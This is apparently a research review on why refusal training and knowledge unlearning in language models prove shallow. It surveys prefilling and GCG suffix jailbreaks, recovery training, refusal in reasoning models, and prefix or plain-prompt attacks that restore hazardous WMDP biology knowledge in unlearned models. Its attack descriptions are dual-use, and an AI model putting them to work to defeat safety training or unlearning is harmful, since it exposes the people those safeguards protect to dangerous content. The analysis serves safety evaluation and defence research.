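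Preference training can affect more of a reply than it usually does if the training is organised differently. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training in stages, and scores how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average score was 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version, so even ordinary DPO had some effect well past the opening. The staged version was also more robust to prefilling.

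### Refusal at any point in a reply

A model that recovers from a bad opening may still fail later. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a reply begin as a refusal and then inserting a short piece of a harmful answer at a random point. Despite the initial refusal, more than 75% of these replies turned harmful in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

They then gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of further training. The ranges below cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens:

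| Further training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from a bad opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery at any point | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The first row shows that more ordinary refusal training does not solve the problem, at least for prefilling. The second and third rows show that models resist best where they have been trained to recover. Lyu and colleagues conclude that deeper refusal is an incomplete goal, because the underlying weakness is the models' tendency to continue a text the way it started.

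Recovery training at any point also reduced GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5% on 200 HarmBench requests. This is a proportionally larger drop than Qi and colleagues found, but the two studies used different requests. Lyu and colleagues also compared their model under GCG with the original chat model, not with one trained on extra ordinary refusals. A low success rate for plain GCG doesn't guarantee that a defence will resist stronger attacks, since the RR defence had the same 2.5% rate before a stronger attack broke it.

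*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence that models keep distinguishing harmful from harmless text well into a reply. When researchers inserted, mid-reply, the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless replies, and more clearly so in longer replies. The signal was much weaker at the tokens the model had generated itself. A model can therefore hold information about harm late in its reply and still not stop.

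### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Shortly before GCG appeared, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two other reasons why refusal training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can learn to read an unusual encoding during pretraining without ever seeing an example of refusing a request written in it.

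Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by designing readable prompts, rather than optimised strings, to attack GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' safety testing. One prompt told the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. When the researchers changed the phrase to "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful replies. This suggests that the words of agreement mattered, not just the instruction to begin in a certain way.

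The competing-objectives and shallow-refusal explanations overlap. Wei and colleagues explain that the model first follows a harmless instruction about how to begin its response, and that after this opening a refusal would be an unlikely continuation in ordinary text. The second step is close to Lyu and colleagues' account. The main difference is the first step, in which the user's instruction outweighs the model's training to refuse.

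Mismatched generalisation differs more from the token-depth account because it concerns the prompt rather than the reply. A line of gibberish is very unlike the requests in most refusal training. Refusal might therefore fail to generalise to prompts with suffixes, however deep it is on familiar prompts. If so, training on varied prompts with suffixes should help more than training on replies that begin to comply and then refuse. This could also explain why Qi and colleagues' retrained model remained vulnerable to GCG after it had become highly resistant to prefilling.

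*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes both ideas as hypotheses about why attacks work, and says that the reasons are not well enough understood. An attack designed around a hypothesis can succeed for some other reason, and one suffix may exploit several weaknesses at once.

### Other behaviours that optimised inputs can override

Neural networks in general are vulnerable to optimised inputs. To fool an image classifier, an attacker takes a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the loss $L(x + \delta, y)$ as large as possible. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that image networks remain vulnerable to such changes. If a tiny change in the pixels makes a classifier label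 a dog as a toaster, few people would conclude that its training on dogs affected only a thin outer layer of the network.

Refusal is one of many behaviours that attackers can override this way. Carlini and colleagues, for example, could produce arbitrary unwanted behaviour in image-reading models by altering the input images. Altered images can also cause refusals. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) reports images that made LLaVA-1.5 refuse 88% to 94% of safe questions. If such attacks show that refusal is shallow, they also show that the model's willingness to answer harmless questions is shallow.

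Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, used GCG to produce many kinds of behaviour in Llama-2-7B-Chat:

- One string of 256 tokens made the model output a chosen sequence of numbers every time.
- A customer service bot with instructions never to give refunds promised one in every trial, and asked for the customer's bank details.
- Other strings made the model refuse whatever the preceding text was, or end the conversation at once.
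- An attack on basic facts made the model name Dwight Schrute, a character from the sitcom *The Office*, as president of the United States.

The last of these is particularly relevant because Llama learned facts about the presidency in pretraining, and few people would say that this knowledge affects only the first few words of a reply. Yet the model accepted the false premise and elaborated on it, much as a jailbroken model continues a harmful answer after "Sure, here is".

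Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, found something similar for single tokens. Given a passage from Wikipedia, they searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that would make a particular token the most likely to come next. This worked at least 85% of the time for each of the 75 tokens that were originally most likely. A short prompt sometimes made even the least likely token the most likely. These results cover only the next token, so they don't imply equal control over a long answer.

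Wei and colleagues argue that jailbreaks differ from attacks on classifiers because a classifier under attack makes an error, while a jailbroken model uses an ability it has. This is a fair objection to a simple analogy, since the correct details in a jailbroken answer need a source and a wrong label does not. But the objection concerns the content of the answer and doesn't show that the refusal was easier to override than other behaviours.

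Overriding a behaviour for a few words doesn't always change the rest of the reply. In one of Geiping and colleagues' tests, a string made Llama-2-13B-Chat begin with an insult, but the model then wrote that this was "a safe and respectful space". How a reply continues after a forced opening is better evidence of a behaviour's depth than whether a search can force that opening.

### A test that would separate "shallow" from "not robust"

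The right comparison would be to run the same search against refusal and against another well-established behaviour in the same model. If a model declines questions about cheese and answers questions about bread, one search would look for suffixes that make it answer questions about cheese, and the other for suffixes that make it decline questions about bread. Both searches would use the same number of tokens and steps, and their target responses would be equally unlikely at the start.

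If the two searches succeeded equally often, the suffixes would show that the model isn't robust, but nothing specific about refusal. If answers about cheese were much easier to obtain, refusal would be unusually fragile. Testing whether it is also shallow would take a second experiment. The experimenter would supply the first five, 10 or 40 tokens of the unwanted reply in both cases and measure how often the model returned to its normal behaviour. If refusal is shallow, the model should recover less often on cheese than on bread.

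Geiping and colleagues come close to the first test, since they applied one search method to many behaviours of one model. But they varied the string length (8 to 256 tokens) and the number of search steps (500 to 3,000) to suit each task. They also measured success by how much of the target text appeared in the output, not by whether the model had given a useful answer. Their results show that suffixes can override a wide range of behaviours, but they don't show whether refusal is easier to override than the others.

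Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues carried out part of the second test. They supplied openings to harmful answers and measured recovery, but did not run a matching test on a behaviour unrelated to refusal. Lyu and colleagues attribute poor recovery to a general tendency to continue text consistently, which is a reason to expect it in other behaviours too. If it does occur there, shallowness may be a common property of what language models learn from further training, or of how they generate text.

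### Models that reason before they answer

In an ordinary chat model, refusal can first appear in the first token of the reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so the decision to refuse may come long before the first visible word.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested where refusal is determined in four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five final answers from each chain, then scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. Fixing the chain considerably reduced the variation in all four models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost entirely settled before the visible reply began.

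Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentence that decided the outcome on 32 prompts whose outcome varied between chains. They kept progressively more of the chain and had the model write the rest 10 times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence was often decisive. For one request about fraud, an opening in which "someone is asking me" led to a score of 0.00, while one in which the model was "trying to figure out" the same thing led to 0.98. The same sentences had similar effects on another model trained on the larger model's reasoning.

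This resembles shallow refusal, except that it happens earlier. In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, outcomes became settled gradually over the chain of thought, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to reason about its safety rules. The DeepSeek model's documentation doesn't mention such training, but the two models also differ in size, design and other aspects of training. The 32 prompts were selected because their outcomes depended on the chain, so we can't infer from them how often the first sentence decides the outcome in general.

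Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, an internal refusal signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. In better-trained models, it dropped little or not at all. A chain of thought can therefore contain signs of refusal that don't carry over into the reply.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request and state a decision before replying. Its predictions differed from those of the untrained model mostly during the assessment. The difference peaked around the decision and was small afterwards. When the researchers overwrote the decision, some replies became safer and others less safe, although training had also made the replies somewhat more resistant. Much of the refusal still depended on a short stretch of text, though no longer on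 the opening words of the visible answer.

### What kind of shallowness the evidence supports

Prefilling, comparisons with base models, and recovery training provide most of the good evidence that refusal is shallow, in the sense of token depth, in ordinary chat models such as Llama-2 and Gemma. Suffix attacks fit this account and benefit from the weakness, but a successful suffix alone shows only that the model isn't robust to that input. For reasoning models, the visible opening of the response is the wrong place to measure depth, and results so far differ between models.

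Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, use "shallow" in a different sense, to describe models that reject harmful requests without reasoning about what makes them harmful. Such a model could still return to its refusal at any point in a reply, so evidence about token depth doesn't show whether its refusals are based on understanding.

Neither kind of shallowness measures how much a model knows. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds some support for the idea that post-training changes refusals more easily than it changes broader knowledge. But it warns that this doesn't show that post-training affects only style, or that safety is just a filter added at the end.

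Refusal training doesn't aim to remove facts, and even the recovery training that deepened refusals only taught the model to continue its response differently. A model could have a very deep refusal and still retain the facts, and six steps of fine-tuning on 100 examples are hardly enough to have taught Llama-2-7B-Chat the answers to hundreds of other requests. A suffix that gets a refusal-trained model to answer defeats the refusal, but it doesn't contradict any claim that the facts were gone. Developers who use unlearning for safety do claim that the facts are gone, so a correct answer from an unlearned model would count against their claim.

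## What have optimised strings recovered from models trained to forget hazardous knowledge?

In the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, Li and colleagues ran an early suffix attack on a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. The attack failed completely, and they took this as a sign that the unlearning was resilient. Later in 2024, Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack and recovered most of the biology accuracy that the unlearning method RMU had removed from a smaller model.

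### GCG fails against RMU

In early versions of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method called CUT, a forerunner of RMU, to the open chat model Yi-34B. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) and from 45.8% to 29.2% on the cybersecurity questions (WMDP-Cyber). Guessing gets about 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%.

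Li and colleagues then took one biology and one cybersecurity question and reworded each slightly so that the original Yi-34B would refuse it. GCG got the correct answers out of the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single GPU. They describe the experiment as qualitative, and two prompts are too few to estimate a success rate.

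The result on the original model shows that the search was working and could overcome a refusal. But the unlearned model produced nonsense rather than refusing, and the experiment doesn't show that GCG can overcome nonsense output, even in a model that still has the knowledge.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out why it might not. In an RMU model, let $h$ be the activation at the layer that receives the noise, $u$ the fixed noise vector, $c$ its scale and $\epsilon$ a small error. On text about a forgotten topic,

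$$h \approx c\,u + \epsilon$$

GCG's gradient has to pass through this layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the one-hot vector $e_i$ of token $i$ is

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\top} \nabla_h \mathcal{L}$$

If $h$ stays close to $c\,u$ whichever token is used, the first factor is close to zero, and so is the gradient. In the cheese example, GCG estimated that replacing "lamp" with "moss" would change the loss by −3.0. In an RMU model, the estimates might be −0.0002 for one word and 0.0001 for another. Their order would depend mostly on the leftover error, so the shortlist would be little better than a random draw. The exact tests that normally reveal bad estimates wouldn't help much either, because a swap that leaves $h$ unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged.

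The argument depends on how closely real activations match the noise vector. Dang, Pham and colleagues measured this on Zephyr-7B, a smaller open chat model, and found a near-perfect match when $c$ was large, although large values also damaged general knowledge. They ran no new attack and cited the two-prompt experiment as implicit support. That experiment fits their derivation only loosely. CUT shifted the original activations in chosen directions instead of replacing them with one fixed vector, so the resulting activations could still vary with the text.

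They conclude that RMU both erases knowledge and keeps it from resurfacing. The derivation supports only the second claim, and only for searches that rely on this gradient. A flat gradient gives the search no signal to follow, even if every fact is still in the weights.

### Why an affirmative opening wouldn't have helped

Łucki and colleagues began by chatting with an RMU model, and found that it also broke down on innocent questions. When they asked how to protect themselves from bacteria, it started with sensible advice about washing hands, then wrote "sananitizer", and a few lines later produced disconnected fragments. They suggest a feedback loop in which a slightly suspect word adds noise, which spoils the next words, and those words add more noise.

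They also compared the activations at successive tokens of a biology question. Before a certain technical word, the activations were moderately similar to one another. From that word on, they were very different from the earlier ones but nearly all alike, with cosine similarities above 0.8 at the last retrained layer. The noise therefore began at that word and continued through the rest of the prompt, including any suffix after the question.

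Next they supplied the first part of a correct answer and let the RMU model continue. It still produced nonsense, however much of the answer they gave it. Llama-2-7B-Chat, by contrast, often continued a harmful answer after only a few tokens. GCG had almost no gradient to follow on the RMU model, and even if it had found a suffix that produced "Sure, here is", gibberish would probably have come next.

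### A prefix fitted to six questions

Unlike GCG, the adapted attack selects strings partly by how close they bring the unlearned model's internal activations to those of the original model, not only by the words the model outputs. It also puts the string before the question instead of after it, so that the string can act before the model detects the topic.

Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was a public RMU model, and they trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with DPO. The DPO model had only had refusal training and served as a comparison. They optimised prefixes on six WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong, then tested them on the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio.

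Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for RMU, from 29.5% to 46.0% for NPO and from 27.9% to 49.0% for DPO. The original model scored 64.4%. The increase for RMU is about 300 more correct answers, so learning the answers to the six search questions couldn't account for it. The prefix could still have helped in subtler ways.

To compare the three models, we can calculate how much of the lost accuracy came back:

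$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{with prefix}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The shares below follow from the published accuracies. The middle column is for prompts in the chat template:

| Model | Biology | Biology, chat template | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 62% | 51% |
| NPO | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 58% | 53% | 35% |

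The cybersecurity column is the least reliable because the original model scored only 42.6% on those questions, which left little accuracy for unlearning to remove. The gap was about 10 points for NPO and 9 for DPO, and the sampling error on each score is about one point.

The DPO row helps in interpreting the other two because refusal training doesn't aim to remove knowledge. Further training on 1,000 examples from outside the forget set later restored the biology scores of all three models, so the knowledge was still easy to recover from the DPO model. Yet the prefix recovered only 58% of that model's lost accuracy. Recovering 47% from the NPO model therefore doesn't mean that NPO had erased the rest, since much of the shortfall could come from the attack.

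Łucki and colleagues say that NPO shows signs of deep unlearning, because it resisted their methods better than RMU and DPO did. The plain biology results fit this ranking, but in the chat template the prefix recovered about as much from NPO as from DPO. NPO had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, so some of its resistance may reflect general damage.

Raw accuracy also obscures how little an unlearned model shows before the attack, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $A = k + 0.25(1 - k)$, which gives

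$$k = \frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, the original model answered 53% of the questions from knowledge, while the RMU model did so for 7% without the prefix and 39% with it. These figures are rough because real models also have partial knowledge, which might let them rule out two of the four options.

The search used the original model as its guide. Anyone with that model could ask it the questions directly, so the attack is better evidence of what the unlearned weights contain than of what a typical user could get. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that they assume far more access than RMU's designers, who assumed a user who sees only the model's outputs.

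### Right letters and wrong replies

The accuracy figures come from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, so the model doesn't have to write anything. When Łucki and colleagues let the attacked RMU model write replies, they found it easy to restore fluent conversation, but the answers were often incorrect and overconfident.

To study this, they collected 24 prefixes of varying quality and had the RMU model write 50 tokens after each question. The original model then scored how natural the text looked, using perplexity:

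$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 1 for text that the scoring model predicts with certainty, and rises as the text becomes less predictable. Among prefixes that left accuracy below 40%, those that produced more natural replies also tended to have higher accuracy. Above 40%, this pattern didn't hold. The prefixes with the highest accuracy didn't produce the most natural text, and accuracy varied widely among those that did.

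Someone who judged these attacks by reading the replies could therefore overestimate or underestimate them. A fluent answer might be false, and a page of fragments might come from a model that ranks the correct option first. The 53.9% is good evidence that the prefix restored the model's ability to pick out correct options, but these replies suggest that it often wouldn't let a user obtain correct written explanations.

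### Searching for the forgotten answer itself

The Dynamic Unlearning Attack in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to GCG. It searches for one suffix that works on many questions, but its target is a reply that contains the forgotten answer, not an opening such as "Sure, here is". Premise 4 therefore can't be taken for granted, at least when the search and the test use the same questions.

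The paper tested ordinary facts, not hazardous ones. It used the unlearning method NPO to make ten versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to forget a different subject. In the paper's illustration, the subject is J. K. Rowling, and the unlearned model names J. R. R. Tolkien as the author of Harry Potter.

The experiment varied what the attacker knew. In the easiest setting, the search used the test questions. In a harder one, it used other questions GPT-4 had written about the same subject. In the hardest, it used five additional unlearned models and questions about different subjects. In each setting, Yuan and colleagues ran the search once on the unlearned model and once on the original.

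The suffixes raised the score by up to 15 points. They helped less when the attacker didn't have the test questions or the subject, but still did better than questions rephrased by GPT-4. Suffixes found on the original model worked almost as well as those found on the unlearned one, and slightly better in the middle setting, so an attacker may not need the unlearned model's weights.

The paper says the attack recovered forgotten knowledge in 55.2% of questions, but this figure is probably the average score under attack rather than a share of questions. The results are in ROUGE-L recall, which measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply in the right order. The original model scores 76.9 on this measure, and the NPO model scores 40.3 without an attack. A gain of 15 points would bring the NPO model to about 55. If 55.2 is the average score, the model had most of it before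 a suffix was added.

This measure also gives credit for wrong answers. If each initial counts as a word, "J. R. R. Tolkien" matches one of the three words in "J. K. Rowling" and scores 33%. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from replies that moved closer to the right wording without naming the right person. The setting with different subjects provides the best evidence for retained knowledge, because a suffix found on questions about one person is very unlikely to contain facts about another, but it was also one of the settings where the suffixes helped less.

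Yuan and colleagues then trained a more robust version of NPO. During unlearning, they repeatedly disturbed the model's activations in whatever way best brought the answer back, and trained the model to withhold the answer anyway. The score on forgotten facts fell to 15.5 without an attack, and the suffixes raised it by only about half as much as before. But the score on neighbouring facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 75.1 to 63.3.

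### Plain prompts against eight methods

Recovering the knowledge doesn't always require an optimised string. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP-Bio using only prompts a person could write. They turned the questions into poems and conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, and put unrelated filler text in front of them.

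Filler text in Hindi raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, after unlearning with a method called ELM, from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. That recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy, slightly more than the optimised prefix recovered from RMU. Premise 4 is easy to defend here, since nobody fitted the filler to the questions and it had nothing to do with biology. Jang and colleagues chose the best of several prompts after seeing the results, but chance differences between prompts would account for a few points at most.

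None of the prompts had a comparable effect on the other seven methods, including RMU and TAR, a method designed to resist later tampering. Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU and TAR remove knowledge robustly. For RMU, this conflicts with the results of Łucki and colleagues, who had already used an optimised prefix to raise the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9%. Both sets of measurements can be right, since the optimised prefix brought out knowledge that the plain prompts didn't. The failure of the plain prompts therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

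TAR and three of the other methods also did worse on a short version of MMLU. Jang and colleagues point out that a model that has lost general ability may resist a prompt only because it answers everything less well.

The study also shows how much a score can depend on the format of the answer. Jang and colleagues scored the model's actual output and treated any reply other than a single letter from A to D as a guess, worth 25%. Only 40% of the RMU model's replies were in the right format, but about 40% of those were correct, so its overall score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%, or 31%. ELM scored about the same, but 90% of its replies were in the right format and only about 30% of those were correct.

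The higher accuracy of RMU's well-formed replies could mean that bad formatting concealed knowledge the model still had. It could also mean that the model gave well-formed replies mainly to questions that hadn't triggered the noise, which may have been the less specialised ones. Scoring by letter probabilities gave similar results overall, which Jang and colleagues take as evidence that formatting wasn't concealing the models' answers.

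### The results together

The scores in this table are accuracies on WMDP-Bio, except for Yuan and colleagues, who used ROUGE-L recall, and Li and colleagues, who gave no score:

| Study | Model and method | What the search was given | Before | With added text | Original model | Control model attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yi-34B, CUT | Two prompts, 2,500 steps | – | Gibberish | Correct within 50 steps | No |
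| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Six questions and the original model | 29.9% | 53.9% | 64.4% | No |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, NPO | Six questions and the original model | 29.5% | 46.0% | 64.4% | No |
| Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, DPO | Six questions and the original model | 27.9% | 49.0% | 64.4% | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, NPO | Questions and their forgotten answers | 40.3 | About 55 | 76.9 | No |
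| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, ELM | No search | About 30% | 57.3% | 66.5% | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Zephyr-7B, RMU | No search | About 30% | Little change | 66.5% | No |

No study attacked a control model, so premise 5 remains untested. This matters for multiple-choice questions because a model that had read ordinary biology textbooks, but had never seen the hazardous papers, could probably rule out some options and score above 25%. RMU pushes a model below that level because the noise stops it from processing the question properly. A prefix that only removed the noise would raise the score even if the model had lost every hazardous fact.

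If the control model scored, hypothetically, 40%, then about 10 of the 24 points that the prefix recovered from the RMU model could reflect ordinary biology and test-taking skill, and only the other 14 would be evidence of retained hazardous knowledge. If the control scored 30%, nearly all of the increase would count. The case for retention looks strong because the attacked model came within 11 points of the original, but we can't tell how much hazardous knowledge the RMU model retained without the control score.

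### New methods and new targets in 2026

Much of the newer work changes the unlearning method instead of the search. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with directions that represent concepts. When they pushed Zephyr-7B's activations on hazardous text towards a direction for truthfulness, its average score on the two WMDP subjects fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%.

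Any strong enough push in the middle of the model may disrupt its access to facts about biology. This is more plausible than a push towards truthfulness having erased them. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues designed these variants to study side effects, not to make unlearning more robust, and a score near chance doesn't show how well they would withstand a determined search.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the information itself. Their method, REPO, adds a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether each token belongs to a toxic or a harmless continuation. REPO trains the model to make the classifier fail, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to those of the original model. If the activations are indistinguishable at the last layer, the next-word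 predictions must be similar too, because the model computes them from those activations.

They report that REPO withstood the adapted attack from Łucki and colleagues, while earlier methods did not. This attack is a more demanding test than plain GCG because it is designed to restore the original model's activations directly. But the models were small (two sizes of GPT-2, and Gemma 2B), and the training removed toxic language rather than factual knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show whether REPO could remove what a model knows about biology.

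*Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on code models with about 7 billion parameters, to make them forget outdated ways of calling software libraries. After every method, simple classifiers could still distinguish outdated from current usage in the activations, as well as they could in the original model. A small amount of further training also brought the outdated code back. This supports the suspicion that unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it, but the recovery didn't depend on an optimised string, so it doesn't show how well string searches work on such models.

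### What a failed attack shows

Łucki and colleagues found that plain GCG failed against RMU, as did supplying part of the answer. Rephrasing, translation and adding examples to the prompt didn't help much, and random changes to the spelling of the questions barely affected accuracy. But when they used the model's activations to decide where to make the changes, the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original shrank to 2.2 points on the altered questions. The gap may have shrunk partly because the altered spelling also made the questions harder for the original model.

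An effective string can appear to fail if it is tested with the wrong prompt format. One optimised prefix gave an accuracy of 51.4% with the chat template and 31.2% without it. An evaluator who tested it only without the template would have reported almost no recovery.

How much a failure tells us depends on how often the search would succeed if the knowledge were there. Call that rate $s$, and let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the knowledge is absent. If the search never produces the answer when the knowledge is absent, then after a failure

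$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)(1 - s)}$$

If the knowledge is equally likely to be present or absent before the search, a failed search with $s = 0.95$ makes absence 95% likely. A failed search with $s = 0.2$ makes it only 56% likely, and one with $s = 0$ leaves it at 50%, however long it runs.

Li and colleagues in effect measured this rate on the original model, where GCG succeeded on both prompts. They needed the rate for a model with the same disruption but with the knowledge still in place. RMU has since turned out to produce nearly that kind of model. When Łucki and colleagues directly cancelled RMU's change to the activations, accuracy returned to 64.7%, level with the original model, so nearly all the knowledge must have survived. Plain GCG therefore probably has an $s$ near zero on noise-based unlearning, and its failures there are almost no evidence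 that knowledge has been removed. Łucki and colleagues also warn that noise can make GCG evaluations look misleadingly good.

The same question applies to REPO. Łucki and colleagues designed their attack around the way RMU disrupts a model, and nobody knows how often it would succeed against a model that still had its knowledge after training like REPO's. To find out, a researcher could teach a model some harmless invented facts, apply REPO only until the model stops giving them, and confirm that the facts are still there by checking that a little unrelated training brings them back. Running the attack on the model before that unrelated training would give an estimate of $s$.

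## Could the optimised string supply the answer itself?

A search that can make a model output almost any text can also make it output a fact it never learned. If a string produced the name of the hero's godfather this way, the reply would look like recovered knowledge. Premise 4 excludes this case, so to test it we need to know what information was available to the search and whether the string could have carried any of it into the reply.

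### Forcing a model to output a chosen text

Zou and colleagues used GCG to make Vicuna output 88% of their chosen texts word for word, and Llama-2-7B-Chat 57%. AutoPrompt succeeded for only 3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The texts came from a set that ranged from 3 to 44 tokens in length, and each search could optimise 20 tokens. Because the search was given the text as its target, a success doesn't show that the model had stored that text.

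Arbitrary numbers make this clearer, because a model has no reason to have learned them. Geiping and colleagues used 256 tokens to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output a 15-digit number that it had a 0% chance of giving in reply to an ordinary message. With strings limited to Chinese characters, they also made the model output chosen web addresses, one of which was completely new to it. These results show that the strings controlled the output, not that the model had already learned it.

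Control of this kind can require a string with room for far more information than the output contains. A random 15-digit number contains about 50 bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. A string of 256 tokens, each chosen from the roughly 25,400 that Geiping and colleagues allowed, can hold about 3,750 bits, or 75 times as much. The ratio isn't fixed, since shorter strings worked for some targets. But longer numbers needed longer strings, and the string may have to grow faster than the number.

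Forced outputs are also a problem for definitions that require only that some prompt produce the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded in a model if any priming context makes the model reproduce it, and reserves "knowledge" for facts that the model gives however someone phrases the question. The rule for encoding is reasonable for the paper's contexts, which are natural source texts cut off just before the answer. If we applied it to optimised strings, we would have to say that Llama-2-7B-Chat had encoded both the 15-digit number and the false claim of a Dwight Schrute presidency.

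### How much information the answers require

Feng and colleagues argue that the prefix Łucki and colleagues used on the unlearned Zephyr-7B could have contained the answers to the test. It had 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which gives it a capacity of

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The test, WMDP-Bio, has just under 1,300 questions with four options each. It takes two bits to specify one of four options, and the attacked model got about 55% of the questions right, so Feng and colleagues estimate the information needed as

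$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

On these figures, the answers would only just fit. But the second estimate is too high, because it charges two bits for every correct answer, including those the model could have got by guessing. A better measure is the smallest number of bits per question that allows a model with no knowledge to reach accuracy $p$:

$$R(p) = 2 - H(1-p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

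where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$. This gives zero bits at 25%, which guessing achieves for free, and two bits at 100%. At the measured accuracy of 53.9%, it gives 2 − 0.996 − 0.731, or about 0.27 bits. For all 1,273 questions, that comes to about 350 bits.

Just 350 bits can be enough for 686 correct answers. If a fixed book contains roughly $2^{350}$ answer sheets, all filled in at random, we can expect the best sheet to match about 54% of the correct answers, whatever those answers are. Someone who has the book needs only the number of that sheet, which takes about 350 bits to write down.

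The 24-token prefix had more than four times the capacity it needed to encode the answer. Feng and colleagues are right that the string's size doesn't rule out injection, and the spare capacity is greater than they suggest.

### Capacity is not transfer

A blank disk may be large enough for an answer key, but the key is on it only if someone with access to the key put it there. The same goes for a string. Let $K$ be the answers to the questions that the search didn't use, $U$ the attacked model, $Z$ everything else the search consulted, and $S$ the finished string. Then

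$$I(K; S \mid U) \le I(K; Z \mid U)$$

where $I(K; S \mid U)$ is the number of bits that the string reveals about the answers beyond what the attacked model already contains. The right-hand side is the same quantity for the material the search consulted. If that material reveals nothing about the answers, neither can the string, even if it is a thousand tokens long.

Łucki and colleagues fitted their prefix to six questions. The answers to those six amount to at most 12 bits, and the search did not use the other 1,267 answers directly. It did use the original model as a guide, which could answer most of the test. But in the objective as Feng and colleagues write it, the search compares the two models only on the questions it was given, so a token that helped only with the other questions would not have improved the objective.

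The attacked model would also have to decode the hidden answers. Each question arrives separately, with the same 100 tokens in front of it, so the model would have to find the part of the gibberish that applied to that question, using a code that nobody had trained it to interpret. We have no evidence that Zephyr-7B can do this, and a search over six questions could hardly have produced such a code by accident.

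The string could, however, encode a simple rule for guessing answers. If the longest option is correct more often than chance, a prefix that made the model favour long options would need only a few bits and would raise the score on hundreds of questions that the search never saw. Such a rule is therefore a more serious worry than a hidden answer key, and testing on new questions doesn't exclude it.

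### Four routes into the string

An answer can reach the string only from something that the search or the researchers had access to. There are four main routes:

| Route | How an answer can get in | What would close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Target text | The search picks tokens that make the model output the answer | Use an opening that doesn't contain the answer |
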